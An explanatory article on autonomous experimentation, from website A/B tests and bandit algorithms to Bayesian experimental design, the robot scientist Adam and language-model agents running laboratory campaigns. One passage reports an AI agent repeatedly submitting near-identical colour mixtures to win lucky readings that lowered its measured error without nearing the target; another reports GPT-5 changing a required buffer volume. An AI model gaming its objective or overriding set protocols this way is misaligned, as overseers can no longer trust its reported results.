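# Autonomous experimentation: algorithms that choose and run their own experiments, and what this does to human oversight and ground truth

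## From recording what engineers specify to choosing what to test

In autonomous experimentation, software chooses interventions, has machines or other programs carry them out, and uses the results to choose the next ones. An intervention is a change made to see its effect, rather than an observation of what would happen anyway. Some systems test wordings and prices on website visitors, and others run chemistry or biology experiments with robotic equipment. For most of computing's history, people made these choices. Engineers specified which events a system recorded, and scientists wrote down the steps of an experiment before anyone ran it.

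Every experiment involves five decisions: what question to ask, what to change, who or what receives the change, what to measure, and what the result means. A person can hand any of these to software and keep the rest, so the word "autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements. The checkout page of an online shop is a convenient example, because the same page can go from a plain log to a self-running experiment in small steps. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

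### A log that engineers define

A programmer at the shop adds a call to the page's code, which runs whenever a shopper presses the checkout button:

```
track("checkout clicked", {
  basket_value: 48.50,
  item_count: 3,
  device: "phone",
  delivery_fee: 3.95
})
```

Each press stores one record with an event name and four named fields. This is engineer-defined tracking, in which people specify in advance which events and fields the system records. From these records, staff can count checkouts by the hour or compare baskets on phones and laptops. They can't work out what share of visitors press the button, because nobody wrote a call for visitors who look at the page and leave. A second call would add those visitors to the records, but further calls wouldn't show what the same shoppers would have done on a different page. For example, if the shop drops its delivery fee in December and clicks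 go up by a fifth, the lower fee may not be the cause, because December shoppers are buying presents and might have pressed the button at any fee.

Well-organised companies document such calls in a tracking plan. *Data Tracking*, a guide from Twilio, which sells event-collection software, recommends that the plan list the events and their properties, justify each one, and state where in the code the call belongs. It also advises teams to start from a business question and to leave out a property until somebody needs it to answer one.

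A plan like this allows oversight because people can read it before any data exist. A privacy officer who finds "home address" among the fields can remove it before the shop stores any addresses. The UK government's website, GOV.UK, publishes its plan, the *Google Analytics 4 implementation record*, for anyone to read. The plan also restricts the software to some extent. In an example in GOV.UK's *Data schemas* (2024), a programmer attaches a field that isn't in the written schema, and the tracking code drops it. Twilio sells a tool that checks live events against the plan after the fact and flags those that don't match. None of this helps if nobody reads the plan, and a list of fields doesn't show what the company will do with the data.

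### Automatic capture

Now the shop replaces its hand-written call with a tool that records every click. PostHog's *Autocapture* describes one such tool, which by default logs page views, form submissions and clicks on links and buttons without any specific tracking code. It also logs "rage clicks", three quick clicks in roughly the same spot. Next month, staff can analyze clicks on a button that nobody thought to tag this month.

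The toolmaker's defaults now partly determine what the tool measures, and the shop's staff list what it should ignore. The tool still doesn't change anything on the page, so it isn't running an experiment.

Deciding what to record by exclusion tends to fail when the exclusions miss something. In January 2018 a customer of the analytics company Mixpanel noticed that its automatic capture feature was sending the contents of password fields. Mixpanel acknowledged in its *Update on Autotrack data collection* (2018) that the feature was designed not to do this. According to The Register's *Web analytics outfit Mixpanel slurped surfers' passwords* (2018), the bug dated back to a March 2017 change in React, a widely used programming library, so it had gone unnoticed for about ten months. Princeton CITP's *No boundaries for credentials* then reported that browser extensions that make a typed password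 visible could cause the same leak on some sites. It argued that neither the site's owner nor the analytics company could be expected to foresee every such alteration of a page. The four-field call doesn't require that foresight, because a password isn't one of the four fields.

### A test that a person designs

To learn how shoppers would respond to a different page, the shop has to show it to some of them. The manager suspects that the delivery fee puts people off, so she has a designer make a version B that includes the fee in the item prices. For two weeks, the website shows each visitor version A or version B at random. This is an A/B test, the most common form of online experiment.

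Suppose 10,000 visitors see each version, and 3,000 press the button on A and 3,300 on B. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.3. The interval measures how much chance could contribute to the difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so people buying Christmas presents are split about equally between them and no longer distort the comparison.

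People still make all the decisions in this kind of test. The software assigns shoppers to versions at random, but under a rule that a person wrote. DevCycle's *Engineering-Led Experiments*, a guide for programmers, tells them to record the hypothesis, the versions, the metrics and the length of the test in advance, and to say for each metric whether a rise or a fall counts as an improvement. That record works like a tracking plan, and a colleague can object to it before any shopper sees version B. Netflix, which runs hundreds of experiments a year in this way, also leaves the final decision to people. *Engineering for a Science-Centric Experimentation Platform* (Diamantopoulos, Wong and colleagues, 2019) describes how data scientists there write the metrics as code and the platform produces scorecards that managers and engineers use in their decisions. But it also reports that as companies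 run more tests at once, they often expect their platforms to reach conclusions without much human involvement.

### A test that adjusts itself

To avoid showing half its visitors the worse page for two weeks, the shop installs a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and shifts towards those that have done well while still trying others. If version B does well on the first day, the algorithm might send it 60% of the next day's visitors.

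The software now chooses who receives the change. It also makes part of the fifth decision, because it acts on the running tally before anyone has considered what the tally means. The arrangement is now a closed loop, in which each result feeds into the choice of the next trial without a person choosing it. The manager could previously leave two things vague but must now specify them exactly. One is the objective, the quantity the system is set to increase, which here is presses of the checkout button per visitor. The other is the search space, the set of experiments the system may choose from, which here contains two pages.

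In the last version of the shop, the manager connects a language model, asks it to increase sales, and leaves it to run unsupervised. The model drafts its own pages, decides whether to test the fee or the button's wording, picks a measure, and makes the winning version permanent. The system now makes all five decisions.

| Arrangement | Question | What to change | Who receives it | What to measure | What it means |
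| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer-defined log | person | no change | no one | person | person |
| Automatic capture | person | no change | no one | mostly software | person |
| A/B test | person | person | person's rule | person | person |
| Adjusted split | person | person | software | person | partly software |
| System that writes the pages | software | software | software | software | software |

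Letting the system choose the measure is risky. Returns take weeks to arrive, so a system that needs quick feedback might use button presses instead of sales. A page that hides the delivery fee until after the customer presses the button would then score very well. To catch this, someone has to compare the score with the ground truth, which is the result people treat as correct when they check predictions and claims. For the shop, that is the money it still has once the returns are in. A manager could choose the same bad measure, but in an A/B test her choice would be in the written plan, where a colleague could question it.

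The plan also contains less than it used to. Before the loop starts, a reviewer can read the objective, the limits of the search space and the code, but not the list of experiments, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Adam, the robot scientist

Laboratories have gone through much the same change. Readers can learn from a written protocol what the experimenters will do, and this remains true when machines do the handwork. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* points out that biofoundries and cloud laboratories, which run experiments on automated equipment, still carry out a human operator's instructions. Adam, a robotic system at Aberystwyth University in Wales, also chose which experiments to run. Its builders, King, Rowland and colleagues, reported the results in *The Automation of Science* (2009).

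Biologists believed that certain enzymes were at work in baker's yeast but did not know which genes encoded them, and Adam looked for those genes. One of these "orphan" enzymes helps the yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam's software searched a database for genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms, found one in the brown rat, and looked for yeast genes with a similar protein sequence. It found three, and each became a hypothesis. A computer model of yeast metabolism then predicted that yeast without the gene would respond differently to certain added nutrients. The robot took strains that each lacked one gene out of a freezer, grew them with and without the nutrients alongside normal yeast, and measured how much light passed through the cultures as they thickened. Statistical software judged whether the difference in growth exceeded chance. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous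 scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the result could then update the model for the next round.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes this way. Twelve of the hypotheses were new to science and reached statistical significance. Of the other eight, six already had strong support in literature that was missing from Adam's database, one fell short of significance, and one was probably wrong.

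The probable error is the most instructive of the twenty. Adam concluded that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and the software could tell the growth curves apart with 92% accuracy, the second-highest figure in the set. But BCY1 also helps regulate metabolism through another kind of protein, a kinase, and that could produce the same growth pattern. The model people had given Adam did not include control by kinases, so Adam could not generate that explanation. Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene does both jobs. More growth experiments of the same kind would only have made Adam's conclusion look firmer.

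The problem was exposed by independent confirmation, a check by a method, person or laboratory that did not produce the result. The team also purified the proteins of the three candidate genes for the lysine enzyme and tested them directly. All three worked, including the one with the weakest statistics of the twelve new findings. Only two of the three genes counted among those twelve, because the literature already supported the third. The evidence for the other ten came from growth curves. Two years later Ross King, who led the project, wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that as far as he knew no outside group had yet tried to reproduce the results.

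### What people still fix

King and colleagues claim that once Adam was in place, cycles of simple experiments needed no human intellectual intervention. That seems fair, but people did a lot to put it in place. They chose the problem and wrote the software. According to the University of Cambridge (2009), two of its biologists helped to build the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. People also set the objective, which was to rule out all but one hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. King noted in Scientific American that this cost included chemicals but not time.

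Nearly every current system, including most laboratories where AI agents plan the work, still depends on people for its objective, search space and equipment. In self-driving laboratories, software selects experiments, and automated equipment runs them and measures the results. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that the successful laboratories needed well-defined constraints and a robust reward structure, though a system can learn some of the constraints as it goes. Software cannot pursue an aim such as finding a "greener" route to a chemical until someone translates it into toxicity scores, waste or cost, and each translation is open to argument.

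The search space matters because the software may test very little of it. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, describes a 2021 system that tuned a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. This saved a great deal of work, but it also meant that the system chose which 7% anyone saw. The person who defines the search space decides which combinations the system can try, but has little say over which of those it does try.

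Equipment limits what an autonomous system can discover. Adam tracked yeast growth by measuring the light passing through the yeast, so it could not have detected a gene whose removal leaves growth unchanged, whichever strains the software picked. Equipment also needs people to keep it running. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* says Adam ran its loop without any human intervention beyond maintenance and supplies, but by King's own account the hardware and software often broke down, a technician had to step in, and nobody could leave Adam running for several weeks and then return to examine its conclusions.

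## How an algorithm chooses its next experiment

People set Adam's objective and search space, but the software still had to choose one experiment from the many within those limits. Every closed-loop system has a rule for making this choice.

The appropriate rule depends on the purpose of the experiments. A biologist who wants to know which gene performs a function needs tests that eliminate wrong answers. A chemist who wants more product from a reaction has little need to map accurately the conditions that produce none. An online shop sells to real customers during its experiment, so it may lose a sale each time it shows a visitor a poor page. Statisticians have a family of rules for each of these situations.

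### Choosing for information

Suppose that exactly one of eight yeast genes encodes a certain enzyme, and a biologist has no reason to suspect one more than another. She can delete several genes from one strain and see whether it still grows without the nutrient that the enzyme helps to make. If it doesn't, the gene is among those she deleted, and otherwise it is among the rest.

The usual measure of her uncertainty is entropy. For hypotheses with probabilities p, it is

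```
H = −Σ p log2(p)
```

and the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely genes give 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one of eight. The information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody can know this figure in advance, because it depends on the result, so the selection rule uses an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

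```
expected information gain = H(before) − average H(after)
```

If the biologist deletes four of the eight genes, either result leaves four candidates and 2 bits of entropy, so the test yields 1 bit. If she deletes only one, there is a 1 in 8 chance that growth stops and identifies the gene, which yields 3 bits. But 7 times in 8 she still has seven candidates and 2.81 bits of entropy, so the test yields only 0.19 bits. The average yield is about 0.54 bits. Under the rule, she therefore deletes four genes, then two of the remaining four, then one of the remaining two, and finishes in three tests. Testing the genes one at a time would take 4.4 tests on average.

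According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the idea goes back to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by the information they could be expected to provide. It extends to noisy measurements. Uber's *Announcing a New Framework for Designing Optimal Experiments with Pyro* (2020) gives an equivalent formula that makes the role of noise easier to see:

```
expected information gain = entropy of the result − entropy due to noise
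```

If the growth test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the two possible results of the four-gene test are still equally likely before she runs it. That uncertainty is 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of it is noise, so the test now yields 0.53 bits of information, slightly less than a flawless test of a single gene. A coin flip yields zero because its result is all noise. Without subtracting the noise, a rule that chose the experiment with the least predictable result would keep flipping the coin.

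Uber's researchers demonstrated the method on a memory test, in which the software estimates the longest list of random digits that a participant can memorise. It starts from earlier findings that people manage about seven digits, with a standard deviation of two. The best first list has about seven digits, because nearly everyone gets very short lists right and very long ones wrong, so those results reveal little. If the participant gets the first list wrong, the next one has five digits. After ten lists the estimate had settled around 5.5 digits, and it was less uncertain than an estimate from testing one list of each length from one to ten digits.

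Scoring experiments like this takes a lot of computing. For each candidate experiment, the software simulates many possible results, and for each result it calculates how the probabilities would change, which usually needs another round of simulation. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls this arguably the most significant barrier to using the method and reviews ways around it. One is to train a neural network on simulated experiments beforehand, so that it can choose each real experiment almost instantly. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of physical experimentation by AI systems, points out that such a network inherits the simulator's mistakes. If equipment never fails in the simulator, the network won't have learned to recognise a failure in the laboratory.

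More computing doesn't help when the true answer is missing from the list of hypotheses. Suppose that a ninth gene, which the biologist never considered, encodes the enzyme. She deletes genes 1 to 4 and the yeast grows, so the software narrows the candidates to genes 5 to 8. She deletes 5 and 6, then 7, and the yeast grows each time. The software now gives gene 8 a probability of 100%, though nobody has deleted it. Deleting it would expose the error at once, but the expected information gain of that test is zero because the software's calculation leaves no uncertainty to reduce. A model that allowed for faulty measurements would leave some uncertainty, but only among the same eight genes. Adam's probable mistake about BCY1 had a similar cause, since its model didn't contain the rival explanation.

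Statisticians have tried to make the rule less dependent on its model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the model is wrong, expected information gain can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. It proposes choosing the experiment with the best worst case, assuming that reality differs from the model by no more than a set amount. Without that limit, the worst case for every experiment is that it reveals nothing, and the method can't tell them apart, so a person still has to decide how wrong the model might be. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a different method does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. Neither method would add candidates missing from the original list, such as a ninth gene.

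Xu and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the model is correct. A test that separates two explanations very well is still useless if the researcher would do the same thing next under either one.

### Choosing for the best result

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction. She can run it at 60 to 110 °C in steps of 10 (the solvent boils just above 110 °C), and each run takes a day. She has tried 60 °C, which gave a 58% yield, and 80 °C, which gave 64%.

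Bayesian optimisation uses two components to choose the next temperature to test. A statistical model predicts the yield at every untried temperature and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its predictions are more certain near tested settings than far from them. An acquisition function then combines each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the software runs the temperature with the highest score.

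Two acquisition functions are especially common. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far, counting a run that fails to beat it as zero. If m is the predicted yield, s its uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and b the best yield so far, then

```
expected improvement = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z),   where z = (m − b) / s
```

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The upper confidence bound is simpler:

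```
upper confidence bound = m + k × s
```

where k is a number that somebody sets. The table gives both for the chemist's problem, with k = 2. Before any data, the model in this example puts every temperature at 50%, give or take 15 points, and it treats temperatures within about 20 degrees of each other as closely related.

| Temperature | Round 1: prediction | Expected improvement | Upper bound | Round 2: prediction | Expected improvement | Upper bound |
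| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 °C | 62.1 ± 2.6 | 0.4 | 67.3 | 60.2 ± 2.0 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 90 °C | 62.5 ± 5.8 | 1.7 | 74.2 | 68.6 ± 2.0 | 0.1 | 72.6 |
| 100 °C | 58.7 ± 11.1 | 2.3 | 80.9 | tested: 71 | | |
| 110 °C | 54.7 ± 13.9 | 2.1 | 82.4 | 68.9 ± 5.5 | 1.3 | 79.8 |

In round 1 the prediction is highest at 90 °C, but expected improvement is highest at 100 °C. There, z is −0.48 and the expected improvement is −1.68 + 3.94, or about 2.3 points. The prediction at 100 °C is lower but much less certain, so a result well above 64% is more likely. The upper confidence bound is highest at 110 °C. With k = 1 it would have been highest at 100 °C, so the choice of k determines which experiment the chemist runs.

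She follows expected improvement, runs 100 °C and gets 71%. This result raises the model's prediction for 110 °C from 54.7% to 68.9%, because the two temperatures are close. The prediction for 90 °C is nearly as high, but it has little uncertainty because temperatures on both sides have been tested. In round 2, both functions choose 110 °C.

The row for 70 °C shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the yield has a narrow peak of 90% there. The model is fitted to results from 60 °C and 80 °C on the assumption that yields change smoothly, so it predicts 62.1% with an uncertainty of only 2.6 points. By round 2 the expected improvement has fallen to 0.0, rounded to one decimal place. The software would try every other temperature first, and if the chemist had time for only two more runs, she would never find the peak.

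Something similar may have happened on real equipment. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match the light absorption of a target mixture at three wavelengths. Each campaign tested 48 mixtures in about four hours without human help. The software chose the first 12 mixtures at random, fitted a Gaussian process for each wavelength, and used a version of expected improvement to choose the other 36 one by one. It matched the first target to within the instrument's measurement error on mixture 21 and the second on mixture 34. It never matched the third, where its final error was about five times its error on the first. The later mixtures in that campaign were almost uniformly red, which Qin and colleagues interpreted as the optimiser settling into a narrow region.

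Faulty runs can also mislead the model. If the stirrer jams during the chemist's run at 110 °C and the software records a yield of 5%, the model will lower its yield estimate for 110 °C and, because it assumes that yield changes smoothly with temperature, for 100 °C too. Xu and colleagues note that a missing or degraded measurement after a failed preparation doesn't show that the conditions themselves are bad. They also recommend independently repeating the experiment with the best result, since the highest of many noisy measurements is probably partly due to luck.

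When experiments are slow or expensive, researchers may also be tempted to optimise a substitute that is easier to measure. Xu and colleagues describe a battery project in which researchers predicted how long a cell would last from its first few charging cycles, instead of waiting for it to wear out. This let them use Bayesian optimisation to screen 224 fast-charging schedules in 16 days. They needed to test the chosen schedules afterwards, and did, because the search had relied on those early predictions.

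### Choosing while serving customers

The online shop switched to a bandit algorithm because, unlike the chemist looking for a good temperature, it minds bad results even when they help it find a better option. But if the algorithm always showed the page with the better record so far, a good page that did badly with its first few visitors might never be shown again. The algorithm therefore needs to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option because its outcome is uncertain, even though this makes immediate results somewhat worse. Bandit algorithms differ in when and how much they explore.

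One well-known rule gives each option the score

```
score = mean + sqrt(2 ln t / n)
```

where the mean is the option's average result so far, n is the number of times the software has tried it, t is the total number of trials of all options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The software shows the option with the highest score. Suppose that 110 visitors have come. Page A has had 100 of them, and 60% pressed the button. Page B has had 10, and 50% pressed it. Page A scores 0.60 + 0.31, or about 0.91, and page B scores 0.50 + 0.97, or about 1.47. The next visitor sees page B, although it looks worse.

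The score of 1.47 is page B's average plus a bonus for having had few trials, and the bonus shrinks with each new trial. The score is not a forecast, since no page can persuade more than 100% of its visitors. If page B went on averaging 50%, the rule would show it to the next 48 visitors before returning to page A. Page B would still get occasional visitors after that, because ln t keeps growing slowly.

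Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, spreads the exploration out. The tutorial chapter *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design* explains that the method chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is the best. The software draws a random value for each page from the range of rates that fit its record, then shows the page with the highest draw. Assuming no earlier knowledge of either page, and based on the shop's figures, page B has about a 25% chance of being better, so about a quarter of the next visitors would see it.

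Randomness helps when results arrive late. A rule without any randomness makes the same choice until it gets new data, so if purchases take a day to register, a whole day's visitors may see the same page. Liu (2015), in *Building behavioral experimentation engines*, simulated algorithms that look for experimental conditions in which people behave surprisingly. Delay badly hurt an algorithm that always chose the condition that currently looked best, but barely affected Thompson sampling.

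A shop testing pages may want to choose one to keep afterwards, or to make the most sales during the test. For the first aim, the tutorial chapter describes a variant of Thompson sampling that never gives any option more than half the traffic, so the alternatives keep receiving visitors. Liu treats the choice between these aims as a trade-off between knowledge and good outcomes for users, and built an algorithm in which a person has to set the weight on each.

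Contextual bandits also use information about each visitor, such as the device or the time of day, to look for the option that suits that visitor instead of the one that does best on average. The best-known early study, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), used records of more than 33 million events in which Yahoo had picked a story for its front page at random. The researchers ran their algorithm through the records in order and kept only the events where it chose the story that the visitor had seen. On those events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the visitor's characteristics. The test needed no new visitors, but it worked only because Yahoo had already shown stories at random to some visitors.

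By 2016 Microsoft had built a general system of this kind, the Decision Service. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports that it raised click rates by 25 to 30% in two live uses. Much of its design dealt with record-keeping. To learn from a choice, and to work out later how another rule would have done, the system needs the visitor's details as they were at that moment and the propensity, which is the probability with which the algorithm chose that option. Ordinary software can easily get these records wrong. A programmer may fetch the visitor's details from a database an hour later, when they already include the click. Or an editor's rule may replace the story the algorithm chose, and the log then records the result under the wrong story. Neither error crashes the software, so the algorithm keeps learning from false data. To prevent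 such errors, the Decision Service made the random choice and wrote the record in the same step. Correct propensities also let analysts adjust for the lopsided data that every bandit collects.

The rules for pages A and B assume that each page's true rate stays the same. Suppose page A averages 60% over 9,000 visitors in December, and its rate falls to 40% in January. Its running average will take another 9,000 visitors to fall to 50%, the level of page B. A shop can reduce the problem by giving old results less weight, but then it has to keep exploring for as long as the page is online.

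### Letting a language model propose the options

The chemist's software can suggest a temperature of 100 °C, but it can't suggest a different solvent unless somebody has put solvents in the search space. A language model can propose options that nobody listed and draw on what people have written about the problem. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes LLAMBO, a system that replaces both components of Bayesian optimisation with prompts. The prompts contain a description of the task, the permitted settings and all the results so far. The language model proposes new settings and estimates how well they will do. The permitted settings still limit LLAMBO's search. The chemist's Gaussian process has an explicit assumption about how smoothly yields vary, which a reviewer can read. In LLAMBO, as Xu and colleagues note, the equivalent assumptions are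 in the prompt or in the language model's weights.

A language model that selects good experiments may simply know the field rather than be learning from the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by shuffling the results. Their agents had five rounds to find genes that affect some property of a cell, such as its output of the immune signal interleukin-2, and could pick 128 genes per round out of more than 18,000. The results came from published datasets. In one version the agent saw each gene's true result, and in the other it saw the result of some other gene. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the agent found on average 59 relevant interleukin-2 genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. For another immune signal it found 79 either way. It was choosing genes from prior knowledge, and the experimental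 results made no visible difference to how many relevant genes it found.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the agents with a bandit rule and a Gaussian process. When the agents used two small open models, one or other of these statistical methods beat them on most datasets. For interleukin-2, the Gaussian process found 148 genes, while the agents found 39 and 33. Claude found more genes than both statistical methods on three of the five datasets. Neither comparison is fair, because the statistical methods had to rely on numerical descriptions of the genes taken from the small models. The shuffling result is more informative, but it applies only to models from 2025 and earlier that had no tools to analyse the data.

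Newer agents, which can write and run code between experiments, do better. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents and numerical optimisers the same starting data and the same number of trials on five kinds of problem. An agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the best numerical method on four of them: artificial mathematical functions, the settings of machine-learning programs, chip layout and molecule design. Its margin in chip layout was small (0.544 to 0.527, where higher is better). On the fifth, database tuning, a form of Bayesian optimisation beat the agent by 0.660 to 0.525.

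Prior knowledge still accounted for part of the agent's performance. Its average score on six realistic tasks fell from 0.595 to 0.465 when Chen and colleagues hid the names of the tasks and their variables. They also ran seven leading models on one task of each kind. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 0.591, and three of the seven scored below a plain Gaussian process, whose average works out to 0.493. The molecule task favored the agents in this comparison, because the Gaussian process did poorly on it and every agent did much better. On the other four tasks, only GPT-6 Astra averaged more than the Gaussian process.

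Results on molecule tasks call for some caution because an agent may do well by recalling existing answers. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) examined an agent on a different set of these tasks, with 50 trials each. Simply submitting known reference molecules reproduced most of the agent's score. But a language-model method still showed some ability when it couldn't look up known molecules, beating REINVENT, an established molecule-design program, over 50 trials.

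Qin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on their robot in a task where recall could hardly help. The model chose mixtures for the same three colour targets, but the variables were called x and y, so it had no indication that it was mixing colours. It matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation had needed 21 and 34 for the first two and had failed on the third. The model tried an equal mixture first and then each liquid alone, fitted curves to the results and made small corrections. It was clearly using its data, unlike the agents in the shuffling test. It never ran the standard Bayesian optimisation package it had available.

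The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only one campaign per target, and the Bayesian optimiser had to choose its first 12 mixtures at random. By its own 12th mixture, the agent had already matched two of the three targets. On the second target, the Bayesian optimiser's final error was about half the agent's. Once the agent had calculated that the remaining error was measurement noise, it kept submitting nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, and on the third target it ran simulations to work out how best to do so. The Bayesian optimiser had no means of planning this. Lucky readings lower the measured error, which was the objective, but they don't bring the mixture any closer to the target.

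Results from chemistry with more variables are mixed. A review passage in *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (2026) reports a live search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. A language-model method came close to the highest yield the reaction's equilibrium allows. It did so within 6 rounds when choosing from 3,700 candidates, and within 10 when choosing from 360,000. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a less successful catalyst campaign with 25 variables and 160 experiments. The language model concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. A team of human specialists with the same number of experiments tried a wider variety of recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the language model.

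These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work, with a language model making the early proposals and a statistical method taking over once there are data. Chen and colleagues tried this on a set of their tasks. An agent that handed over to a Bayesian optimiser partway scored 0.570, and one that made all the proposals itself scored 0.569. The same optimiser without the agent's early proposals scored 0.475. On these tasks, most of the agent's value came from its early proposals, and after that a rule that people can write down worked equally well.

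## AI agents that run laboratory experiments

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Most of the agents in the comparisons above worked on published datasets or benchmark problems. When the tools include laboratory equipment, an agent can order an experiment on real material, read the result and order the next one.

In one large project, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston, which receives instructions remotely through software. The two companies published the results in February 2026, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the work in detail. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, nutrients and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria)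 instead of in living cells. People set the objective of making one green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. This protein glows, so a machine can determine how much of it a mixture has made by measuring the brightness.

### One round, from instruction to result

GPT-5 designed its experiments one plate at a time. Each plate was a plastic tray with 384 small wells that each held 20 microlitres (µL) of mixture. Under the standard protocol, every well received 5 µL of lysate, 2 µL of DNA solution and 2 µL of a basic buffer, and the model decided how to fill the other 11 µL from a list of reagents with known prices. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, each in four wells. The remaining wells were for controls and known amounts of the protein.

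Before the robots ran a design, a program checked its data file against a set of rules using Pydantic, a software library for validating data. Ginkgo's staff wrote the rules, which covered the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats, the reagents in stock and the volumes that the machines could dispense. The team requested twice as many designs from GPT-5 as it needed, because some broke a rule and were not run.

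In the first three rounds, a second language model, prompted to act as the head of a laboratory, also scored the designs that had passed. Smith and colleagues could not show that the scoring helped. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

Ginkgo's software then turned each design into a run of a procedure that the company's staff had written. Robotic arms and a track carried the plate between machines that dispensed the liquids, incubated it at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured its brightness. Software converted brightness into grams of protein per litre by comparing it with the wells that held known amounts. GPT-5 received these figures, wrote a notebook entry about the trends it found, and designed the next plates.

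Two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had changed the required volume of buffer in the file to make room for other reagents, and the wells held more than 20 µL. Staff then added a rule against this. In the other, the model's code divided by a million when converting units of volume, so the wells contained only two of the reagents it was supposed to add, glucose and ribose, and produced no protein.

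Smith and colleagues conclude that such errors affected less than 1% of executed designs. This figure excludes designs the program rejected and includes only flaws that somebody noticed afterwards. Both plates had passed the version of the check in use at the time. Rules of this kind can establish that the robots can run a design, but they catch only the mistakes their writers anticipated.

### What people changed between rounds

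The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different mixtures. Including work outside the numbered rounds, the project covered more than 36,000 on over 580 plates. No person could have designed that many individually in that time, but people repeatedly changed the conditions of the search.

| Round | Plates | What people changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 | adjusted reagent solutions so that machines dispensed them more accurately | first results, with no earlier data to learn from |
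| 2 | 32 | gave the model the first round's results | lower cost per litre, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | bought some of the new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 the internet, analysis tools, a rival paper and fuller records | large improvement in both |
| 5 | 62 | kept much the same approach | lower cost, higher yield |
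| 6 | 128 | scored designs against criteria written by experts | similar cost, much higher yield |

Some of these changes began with GPT-5. In early notebook entries, it criticised the variation between wells that should have given the same result, which was over 40% of the average on some plates. Ginkgo's staff diluted several solutions and altered others that were forming solid particles, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 reagents that weren't on its list. Staff had it rank them, then bought those they could find and added them to the search space. Several ended up in the best mixtures.

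The fourth round is harder to interpret. Just before it, staff switched to a different DNA design, improved their method of preparing lysate, and gave the model its new tools and information. Any of these changes could have raised the yield. Smith and colleagues credit them jointly, and the project ran no parallel plates in which only one of them changed.

The rival paper also mattered because it contained the recipe the project was trying to beat. GPT-5 had suggested some of that recipe's ingredients, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before anyone gave it the paper. But it had not put nicotinamide on its ranked list, and nicotinamide is in the rival recipe and in all six of the best mixtures the project found. The final mixtures therefore draw on the model's prior knowledge, another laboratory's published work and the results of the loop, and nobody has measured how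 much each contributed.

### What the 40% saving compares

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. That is a saving of 40%. Its yield was 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39, an increase of 27%. The two results are connected, since

```
cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre
```

and the new mixture improved both parts of the fraction. A litre of the Stanford mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one works out to about $1,280. At the old yield, the cheaper litre would have brought the cost down to roughly $535 a gram, and the higher yield did the rest.

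Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford mixture, which is 30% lysate. All six of the project's best mixtures are 25% lysate and contain about 40% less DNA than the Stanford mixture. Ginkgo's standard protocol put these amounts into every well, so much of the saving per litre seems to come from a setting that GPT-5 didn't choose. GPT-5 did find other ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA, which is arguably the harder part.

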